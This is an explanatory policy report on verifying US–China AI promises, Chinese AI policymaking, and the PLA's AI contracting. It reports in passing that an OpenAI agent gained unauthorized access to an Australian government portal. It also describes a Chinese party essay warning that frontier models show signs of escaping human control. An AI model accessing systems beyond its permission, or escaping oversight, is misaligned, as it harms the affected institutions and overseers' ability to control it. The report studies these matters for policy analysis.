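# Transparency and verification of AI between China and the United States

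## Transparency, verification and the talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments have held official talks about AI risks since 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a line for telling each other about AI incidents. But neither government can check most of what the other says about its AI. Work on transparency and verification is meant to let them check more of it, by establishing what each side can see of the other's AI, what each could safely show, and what would count as evidence that a promise is being kept.

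The most recent promise shows why verification is difficult. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Even if both armed forces kept this promise fully, neither could confirm by satellite that the other had. An American analyst watching a Chinese exercise, or a Chinese analyst watching an American one, might see a drone hit a target. The picture would be the same whether an officer had studied the target for ten minutes, an officer had pressed a button without looking, or software had done everything.

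### What it means to check a promise

Transparency is how much outsiders can see of a government's or a developer's decisions, capabilities and conduct. A country can become more transparent without its government intending it, for instance when a company posts a model online. Disclosure is a narrower term for information that one side chooses to give the other, whether or not anyone can check it. If the Pentagon sent Beijing its written rules on who must approve a strike, that would be disclosure, but China would still have to trust that commanders follow them.

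When that trust is not enough, states need verification, which means checking a claim or promise against evidence that the party making it does not fully control. In nuclear arms control, much of that evidence came from what diplomats call national technical means, a state's own tools for watching another from outside, such as satellites and signal interception. Satellites work well for counting missile silos but much less well for checking software, which has no visible form, or what an officer did or failed to do before a launch. An intercepted message might occasionally reveal an order, but an agreement could not depend on that happening.

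A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk of misreading or accident without limiting what either side may build. The incident line of September 2026 is one example. A Tsinghua University scholar whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China proposes others: technical exchanges on how to test models for safety, joint or parallel exercises, and talks about terminology. She calls a sweeping framework between the two countries unrealistic. She worries that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and a prompt phone call may do more to prevent that than an inspection. But the caller decides what to disclose, and the other side can verify a warning only by comparing it with other information.

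### What one government may want to know about the other

A government may want to learn who decides a rival's AI policy, what the rival's models can do, who uses them, and what has gone wrong. Evidence that settles one of these questions seldom helps much with the others. For example, Washington could test a Chinese model perfectly and still not know which office in Beijing could order its developer to withdraw it.

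Capability is the best documented, and discussions of it use a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is only a rough measure of capability, but training requires chips, buildings and electricity, which are easier to find than an algorithm. A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it helps with a cyberattack.

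American and Chinese laboratories can download and evaluate each other's open-weight models without asking permission, but they cannot do this with models that the developer keeps on its own servers or has not announced. Outsiders can therefore test official claims about which country is ahead only on the models that both have released, and can only guess about the unreleased ones. In May 2026, for example, Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and Bessent told CNBC that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", according to the Geopolitechs newsletter piece *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

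How a model is used is harder to observe than what it can do. Once the weights are public, the developer has no list of who runs them, and a hospital and a missile designer can download the same file. In his November interview, Bessent said attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but in Reuters' account he did not name a model or an attacker.

A foreign government may learn of an AI failure only if the developer or the victim discloses it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to work out for itself whether the intrusion was a software fault or an American operation.

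Talks give each government a little insight into the other's AI development, whatever the delegations agree. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued for talks on the grounds that Washington would gain insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably make the same calculation about Washington, which gives each delegation a reason to say less than it knows.

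### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met near San Francisco on November 15, 2023, according to *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, a Chinese essay that the Washington think tank CSIS translated. Officials held the first session in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gave a broad agenda in advance, covering the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern".

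The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the ministries and regulators that handle technology domestically. Geopolitechs infers from the makeup of the delegations that Beijing treated the talks as one more pillar of the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk. Although this is an inference, it fits what each side reported afterwards.

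The Geneva talks produced no joint statement. The Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI sector. The Chinese statement also stressed the United Nations' role in governing AI, as an essay at Project Syndicate noted, but the American one did not endorse that. The two governments later agreed to another round, as Geopolitechs reported in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it did not take place. In the essay *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, counted no formal AI talks in the two years after Geneva.

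The only substantive statement of that period came from the two leaders. Biden and Xi met for the last time in November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, and the White House announced that the two sides had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time that the two countries confirmed at leader level that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American research institute that warns about advanced AI, counts it as a public commitment by Xi. Both men probably gave up little by agreeing, since few leaders would want to give that decision away. But the statement set the pattern for the Shenzhen understanding two years later, which also affirmed human control without saying how either side would demonstrate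 it.

### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Trump paid a state visit to China from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and North Korea but does not mention AI.

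American officials confirmed the talks only in passing, on television. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". In the Chinese announcement, Guo had spoken of improving the governance of AI for the common welfare. For some time these statements were the only public record of the May agreement, and they did not make clear what the two leaders had agreed to discuss.

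The talks began in New York on Sunday, September 20, with different people now in charge. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. They mainly discussed trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in a single sentence at the end. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The headline of *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted these talks with Trump's public rejection of the same idea.

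Xi then made a state visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25. He told Trump that the two countries could keep up the dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Each government published its own list of results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit came out late on Friday, September 25. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) followed on Saturday, and China's State Council carried the same wording on AI. The passages match almost clause for clause, which suggests a negotiated text, and they differ in these places:

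| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | no such item among the eight |

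The word "next" implies that both governments counted New York as the first exchange. They also disagree over the name of the technology. The White House claimed that Xi had agreed to a term that does not appear in the Chinese text published hours later. On September 29 Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order, so American documents now use a term that Chinese ones avoid. This probably makes no difference in practice, because the White House means by "SI" what everyone else means by AI, but it could matter in a dispute. Researchers commonly use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so a government that wanted to keep quiet about a failure in an ordinary model could point out that the line is for "SI incidents".

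Neither text includes a definition that would close that loophole. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would warrant a call or what a notification would contain. The White House also limited the scope of the talks. In a post that Stan quotes, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An inspection regime with an international staff would presumably count as drift, though a bilateral one might not.

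In another item relevant to accidents, the Chinese text records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This item is separate from the one on AI, and the text does not indicate which line of communication an officer should use if an AI-controlled weapon went astray.

### Shenzhen in November, and Miami

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the next round of the AI Dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two sides would "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest that officials' public statements about the dialogue have come to verification. Two laboratories that test in the same way can at least compare results,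 but a government could share all its methods without running them on any model that worries the other side.

The round was still pending a week later, on November 17, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. The public record does not show whether officials held a separate session of the AI Dialogue that month or treated the leaders' meeting as the exchange, or whether they compared any testing methods.

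Bessent and Xinhua give different accounts of what the Shenzhen meeting produced on AI. Bessent describes an agreement about the military. Xinhua's Russian-language account, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), attributes its sentence on AI to Xi, who said the two countries should step up contacts and coordination, prevent AI risks, and make sure that AI always stays under human control. The accounts are compatible, but Xi's statement is a call to both countries about AI in general and doesn't mention weapons. A Chinese official who later wanted to deny any specific military promise could quote it in support. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, which might eventually put the promise in writing.

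The two countries kept competing around the time of the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported hand-holding and a brief hug but no settlement over chips. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to Reuters, tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will be up for discussion there, which will limit the leaders' time for AI.

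### Five questions for any promise

None of these texts is worthless. An official in either capital who wants to slow down an autonomous weapon can now cite the president. But someone who has to rely on a promise, or write a better one, needs to know more than its wording, and five questions bring out most of what is missing:

1. Whom does it bind? A state, its armed forces, its companies, or only the leader who spoke?
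2. To what does it bind them? The act or restraint should be plain enough that two hostile readers would agree on whether it had happened.
3. Above what threshold does it apply? Few promises can cover every model, every weapon or every fault.
4. What evidence would show that they keep it, and who controls that evidence?
5. What follows if they break it?

The same two governments can write promises that do well on this test. According to a White House fact sheet, China undertook in May 2026 to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, prorated for 2026, in addition to its earlier soybean commitments. The promise binds China to a specific act, buying farm products, and sets the threshold in dollars. The United States keeps its own export records, so it can check the purchases without relying on China's word. The fact sheet names no penalty, but the United States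 hardly needs a written one because it can raise tariffs.

The Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons has a clear scope. It binds two easily identified states, concerns one decision, and needs no threshold because any use of a nuclear weapon would count. But no one has said what China or the United States could show the other to prove that a human holds the decision, and it is hard to imagine either opening its nuclear command system to do so.

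Bessent spoke for both presidents about the Shenzhen understanding, but it is unclear whether the promise covers contractors, coast guards or a successor in either office. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe a commander who approves each target or one who switches a system on in the morning and then leaves it unattended. Bessent gave more than one answer in a single interview about which decisions require a human. He said humans should take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions and that no "major" operation should start without a human. Most of what armed forces would like to automate, such as air defence against small drones or the sorting of surveillance images, would be covered by "any" but not by "major". He did not say what evidence would show compliance, and whether any evidence could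 do so is a hard technical question. He also named no consequence for a breach, and a government cannot impose one for a breach it does not detect.

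## Finding out who decides AI policy in China

Before relying on a Chinese promise about AI, a foreign government needs to know whether the official making it can carry it out. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side at the New York talks in September 2026, oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States. He does not run the regulator that clears chatbots for public release, the ministry that sets technical standards for industry, or the armed forces. He can probably still deliver what he agrees to if Xi wants him to. But outsiders must judge that mostly from published documents, and some of the most powerful bodies publish very little.

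### The party bodies and the ministries

In China the Communist Party outranks the government, and the same people often hold posts in both. The Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee are at the top. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Xi has spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees the internet regulator. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, oversees economic planning and science. He works through the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body that coordinates the large state programmes in AI, chips and data infrastructure. Zhang Guoqing, another vice-premier, oversees industry. Ding formally oversees the planning agency, but He Lifeng has allies there and keeps some influence over it.

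| Body | What it controls in AI | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo and its Standing Committee | Overall direction | Readouts of some meetings, major party decisions |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Coordination of state research programmes | Little under its own name |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, algorithms, data security, clearance of public AI services | Draft and final rules, short registry entries |
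| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, technical standards | Plans, rules it co-signs |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency | Investment, data centres, economic planning | Plans, rules it co-signs |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding, research ethics | Policy drafts, principles from its expert committee |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's position in international talks | Statements and readouts |
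| Ministry of Public Security (the police) | Cybercrime, network security | Rules it co-signs |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and counter-intelligence | Occasional essays and warnings |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses | Very little about decisions |

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, listed the main documents on governing AI that China had issued since 2017. The CAC issued or co-signed four of them and the police ministry three. The Ministry of State Security and the military issued none.

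### From a complaint to a regulation

Sheehan starts with a finished regulation and traces its terms and requirements back to the people who first proposed them. China's first binding rules on algorithms, for example, cover software that recommends news, videos and products. He follows the term "algorithmic recommendation" back to 2017, when the party turned against ByteDance, later known abroad for TikTok, because its apps let algorithms choose people's news. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC published a draft in August 2021, then issued the final rules with three other agencies that December. The agencies added protections for food delivery workers after scholars and journalists documented how scheduling software endangered them.

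Companies can also shape rules. Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes, and the CAC used the term in the title of its 2022 regulation on them.

An attentive reader could have followed much of this as it happened, but would have missed parts of it. Agencies bargain over a draft before anyone outside sees it. After the comment period ends, outsiders can compare the old text with the new one, but they do not see the discussions that led to the changes. Once a rule takes effect, the regulator and the companies hold most of the evidence about enforcement.

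The CAC's algorithm registry is partly public. Developers must tell the regulator how they trained an algorithm and on which datasets, and must assess its security themselves. The public sees a shortened version only after the registration succeeds, so outsiders can count approvals but not refusals. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, report that developers filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. They read the rise as a sign that Beijing feels able to control what chatbots tell people. That may be right, but the number could also have risen because more companies applied, even if the CAC was no more relaxed than before.

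Some rules have effects that anyone can check. After the recommendation rules came in, platforms added a switch for turning recommendations off, which a foreigner with a phone can confirm. The same rules require companies to "actively transmit positive energy", which is too vague to test. Officials also act in ways that the regulations would not lead a reader to expect. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that authorities in Zhejiang province screen investors before they can meet the leaders of DeepSeek, whose R1 model brought China close to the American frontier in early 2025.

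### The generative AI rules of 2023

The best-documented case of a Chinese AI rule changing in public is the regulation on generative AI. The CAC published a draft in its own name on April 11, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and the truth and accuracy of their models' output. No developer could have guaranteed this, because training data comes largely from the internet, which is full of errors, and language models also produce false statements of their own.

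Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie chatbot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final text, titled "Interim Measures", came out in July. It requires developers to take "effective measures" to improve the accuracy and diversity of their data, whereas the draft had required a guarantee. It also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and test a model internally without being subject to these rules. For anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, that exemption may matter more than the softer wording on data, because a model can be dangerous before its release.

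The list of signatories also changed. Seven bodies signed the final text, with the NDRC second after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese officials treat the order of signatures as one measure of a ministry's influence, with consequences for budgets and careers. Within three months, the NDRC, whose main job is economic growth, had moved close to the centre of AI regulation, at least on paper.

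Comparing the two texts shows that a comment draft in China can be a real proposal, open to change, and that the CAC does not always get its way. It doesn't show why the government loosened the rule. The scholars had objected to the strict draft, and Baidu had lobbied for a looser rule. The weak economy, with youth unemployment at 21.3% in June 2023, and the fear that American chip controls would hold Chinese developers back also gave the government reason to loosen it. The texts don't show which of these mattered most, or whether the CAC gave way by itself, lost to the NDRC, or followed an order from someone above them both.

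The explanation matters for predicting the next rule. If the scholars won the argument, good arguments may work again, but if the weak economy decided the matter, Beijing could tighten the rules once growth recovers. Singer and Sheehan lean towards the economic explanation. They find that since 2017 Chinese leaders have loosened controls on AI when they felt behind and tightened them when they felt strong. They acknowledge that this pattern has been harder to apply since DeepSeek's success, because Chinese AI now looks strong while the economy looks weak.

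### How analysts read Beijing

Analysts who study Chinese AI policy from outside work with a fairly small set of materials. A careful reading goes roughly like this:

1. Start with official readouts. The setting shows how high an issue has risen, so analysts took notice when Xi told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks.
2. Read the party's theory journals and essays by senior officials, and compare their wording with Xi's. A phrase that keeps coming back is usually an agreed line. A new one may be a trial balloon, or just one writer's opinion.
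3. Compare draft rules with final ones, including who signed them.
4. Look at appointments. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why Chinese AI rules are so concerned with speech.
5. Follow the money, and keep spending apart from ambition. Liaoning province's plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027 is a target, and provinces announce many targets.
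6. Check company filings and products for signs that anyone has obeyed.

Translation causes mistakes at every stage. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and the reader has to decide from context which one an official intends. Singer and Sheehan point out that before late 2022, "AI safety" in Chinese policy largely meant control of content. An American who reads every *anquan* as "safety" will take documents that are mainly about censorship as evidence that the government is preoccupied with losing control of AI.

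Another common mistake is to treat a slogan as a plan. In July 2024 a major party meeting called for China to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Some observers expected a government body for frontier AI safety to follow, but months later there was no clear sign of one.

Personnel news can also mislead. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences dropped Liu Guozhi, who had led the military's science and technology commission until 2021, from its list of members. Asia Society's analysts find that the commission's local offices apparently kept working, even though his removal looks like a sign of upheaval in military AI.

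The better analysts say when they are guessing. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds that ordinary people and policy experts fear unemployment, but he attributes that fear to senior officials only "as best as we can tell".

### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The author signs as Qing Yuan and gives no post or institution. In a sentence that caught foreigners' attention, Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that it could even threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this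 the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The sentence ends a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, after mentions of faked recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing then concludes that no country can handle such risks alone. Qing spends most of the essay arguing for cooperation through the United Nations and a new Chinese-backed organisation in Shanghai, and criticises "individual countries" for their export controls. Qing wants governments to begin with less sensitive work, such as disaster relief and public health monitoring. Qing does not name a Chinese agency that should act, propose a deadline, or call for slower development.

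Much of the advice on control comes from Xi. In a July 2026 speech that MIRI quotes, he called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning, and emergency response. Qing lists the same four things in the same order. Singer and Sheehan had found most of the list in Chinese policy a year earlier, so the list seems to be standard policy language.

The warning about human survival goes further than the lines MIRI quotes from Xi on the need to "forestall loss of control". Chinese experts had been moving in this direction for some time. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and grades risks. A year earlier, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) judged that safety was rising among Beijing's priorities but was still tied to geopolitical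 competition.

According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the key term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), as a looser "intelligence burst". In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster until humans cannot keep up, whereas a burst could just be a period of quick progress. The warning about survival stands under either translation, but the looser one would make it less certain that Qing means runaway self-improvement.

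Publication shows some of what people in the party are allowed to say. The journal's editors printed the sentence, and their website ran an extract on November 27 with it intact, so they evidently still stood by it. A Chinese scientist or official who worries about losing control of AI can now cite the party's own journal. But the essay may express only the journal's own view, and it is not evidence that the Politburo has adopted that view, that any ministry has new orders, or that any laboratory has changed how it trains models. The essay came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have had foreign readers in mind, although *Qiushi* appears twice a month and the date may be a coincidence.

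Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, has more obvious power than Qing and different priorities. He published his own essay on AI on September 13. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes his first worry as deepfakes and influence operations that could ruin social stability, and his second as cyber threats. He does not mention human extinction. Chen runs an agency and Qing, as far as outsiders can tell, does not, so Chen's essay is probably the better guide to what the security services will do next.

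The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at the American developer Anthropic had warned about. The TC260 framework is public evidence of that work. Stronger evidence would be a binding rule with a threshold at which a developer must stop, an agency with the power to enforce it, and at least one case of enforcement.

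### Is the system readable?

Sheehan has argued since 2023 that foreigners underrate how much they can learn about how China makes AI policy. He says the country's AI regulations change what companies build, though he accepts that there is some truth in the common objection that Xi and the party can ignore their own rules whenever they like. He also says that analysts who follow the scholars and think tanks that influence the rules can often anticipate the next one.

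His own forecasts have had mixed results. In 2023 he expected more rules on particular uses of AI, and in March 2025 regulators adopted one on labelling AI-generated content. He also thought the CAC's lead might weaken, which it did. But he suggested the science ministry might gain influence, and the NDRC did instead. He expected a comprehensive national AI law in the years ahead, but by July 2025 he and Singer were reporting that Beijing had put it off. Reading the documents helped him predict the general direction of policy, but helped less with the timing or with which ministry would gain influence.

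The argument that the system is closed rests on different decisions. Asia Society's analysts stress that diplomats and trade officials may conduct the talks while people in the security services, the military and the planning system, whom foreigners rarely meet, decide what the negotiators can offer. The analysts consider the central question to be who can explain frontier AI to Xi and shape his view of it, which drafts released for public comment won't reveal.

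Both descriptions can be accurate, because Beijing needs to publish some decisions but not others. Thousands of companies cannot follow a rule unless it is public, but an order to one laboratory or general only has to reach its recipient. Sheehan limited his study to national documents that regulate AI or algorithms, and information control was a central aim of the three main regulations. His success with those documents is little evidence that outsiders would notice if Beijing told a developer to halt or continue a training run. Yet a promise about dangerous models or military AI would depend on decisions of that kind, which state secrecy rules protect.

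### Those who can test and those who can promise

Even a government that wanted to be open might have trouble choosing whom to send to the talks. Asia Society's analysts describe an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test advanced models are usually not the people who can commit the state. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a few other institutes can evaluate models. The Foreign Ministry can negotiate, but it lacks the technical staff and does not have the rank to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the army. It depends heavily on scholars at Tsinghua University for advice.

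Xi could presumably order all of these agencies to cooperate, but he would first need someone to tell him which capability is dangerous and how to measure it, and no Chinese agency clearly has that job. Asia Society's analysts accept that mistrust between the two countries is the deeper problem, but they argue that even leaders who want an agreement will get little from it if no office can work out the details and carry them out.

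They attribute part of the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks to this gap, saying that both sides relied on generalists. Singer and Sheehan instead write that the Americans brought some of their most technical people, the Chinese sent a delegation focused on foreign affairs, and the talks stalled. All of them agree that the Chinese delegation had too few people who knew how to test a model.

The most obvious place to look for the people who decide AI policy in China is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible. But CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai and Beijing laboratories, Tsinghua's governance institute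 and think tanks close to the industry ministry. It does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

An American official who wanted to compare test results with China would therefore have to pick a member institution or ask Beijing to pick one. The choice is awkward because the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy on the Entity List in 2025, which restricts American exports to it. The Shanghai laboratory has published a framework for managing frontier risks, but it has no formal authority to negotiate. Asia Society's analysts hope the official talks will push Beijing to give a few CnAISDA members a proper mandate. They suggest watching whether Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joins the Chinese team, which would be a clue to how Beijing sees the talks. For now, CnAISDA looks useful for finding experts and agreeing on methods,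 but not for obtaining a promise that binds the Chinese state.

A Chinese official looking for a counterpart in Washington would have much the same trouble. The Treasury leads the talks but has little background in AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the government's largest group of model testers, but it works with developers under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order that month set up classified testing of the most capable models for cyber risks, but developers can decline. According to Asia Society's analysts, CAISI and other American officials have also not engaged seriously with China's AI safety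 researchers, even when both attended the same international meetings.

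## Telling whether a Chinese AI developer works for the military

Bessent left open whether the Shenzhen understanding covers defence contractors. If it does, the two governments would have to agree on which companies are contractors, and they currently disagree. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as companies that aid the Chinese military, and Alibaba and Baidu deny it. The dispute also affects safety talks, because American officials and scientists are wary of working with a laboratory that may be supplying the Chinese military.

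### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve the military, and making military resources serve the civilian economy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods, and in 2007 Hu Jintao gave the policy its present name. Xi Jinping later made it a pillar of his defence programme and put more weight on bringing civilian companies into military work. Chinese officials have used the phrase less in public in recent years, apparently without changing their aims, so a company that never mentions it may still take part.

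Most of the tools of China's military-civil fusion policy are incentives. The central government has changed procurement rules so that civilian firms can compete for defence contracts, and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. Provincial governments invest in promising companies, and the city of Beijing has an industrial park named after the policy. Universities sign cooperation agreements with missile and aircraft makers.

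Chinese law can also oblige companies to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation. Neither law requires companies to give every new model to the army, but a company that received a request under either would probably have little chance of refusing.

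American officials have often described Chinese companies' obligation to share technology with the military as total. In January 2020, for example, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Chinese law forces companies and researchers to do so. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai challenged this kind of claim a year later in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A CNAS commentary on the report (2021) accepted that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But it criticised the first Trump administration for trying to ban TikTok partly on the grounds that it was an "active" participant in military-civil fusion, while producing scant evidence of harm to national security.

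The sceptics agree that the policy is important. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that it was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy for overtaking the United States, especially in new technologies such as AI. The disagreement is about what an outsider can infer from the policy about a particular firm. Investigating individual firms is unnecessary if the law makes every Chinese firm a military supplier, but if the state mostly persuades and pays, firms will differ, and an investigator can find out how.

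In peacetime, the army advertises for bidders and subsidises the winners, which fits the second view better. It would have little reason to do this if it could just take what it wanted. This is weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis, when the mobilisation law could apply, or about secret requests from the intelligence services.

### What the army buys, and from whom

The best public evidence comes from the contract award notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related notices published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched the notices for Chinese keywords and had a language model judge each candidate separately. A person decided the cases where the two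 methods disagreed. Their definition of AI is broad and includes drones, simulators and data processing as well as language models, but it excludes medical systems.

The notices name 1,560 organisations that won contracts. McFaul and his colleagues examined the 338 that had won at least two, counting subsidiaries together with their parent organisations. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. Of the 338, 243 (72%) were nontraditional vendors, and two-thirds of those had opened after 2010.

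| Repeat winners, 2023–2024 | Total value of contracts with a published price | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The newcomers won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but mostly small ones. The old defence conglomerates still dominate the expensive work, and China Electronics Technology Group alone won 90 contracts. McFaul and his colleagues say they cannot tell whether China's military-civil fusion policy caused this spread of suppliers. China's private technology sector grew enormously over the same years and might have won much of this business without it. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* had already found in 2021 that most of the army's AI equipment suppliers were private companies founded after 2010.

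The 72% figure covers only organisations that the army had hired at least twice, and leaves out the 1,222 that won a single contract. The study did not count companies that never bid, so the figure cannot be used to work out what share of China's AI companies work for the army. The category also depends on what firms report about themselves, and McFaul and his colleagues think many of the vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

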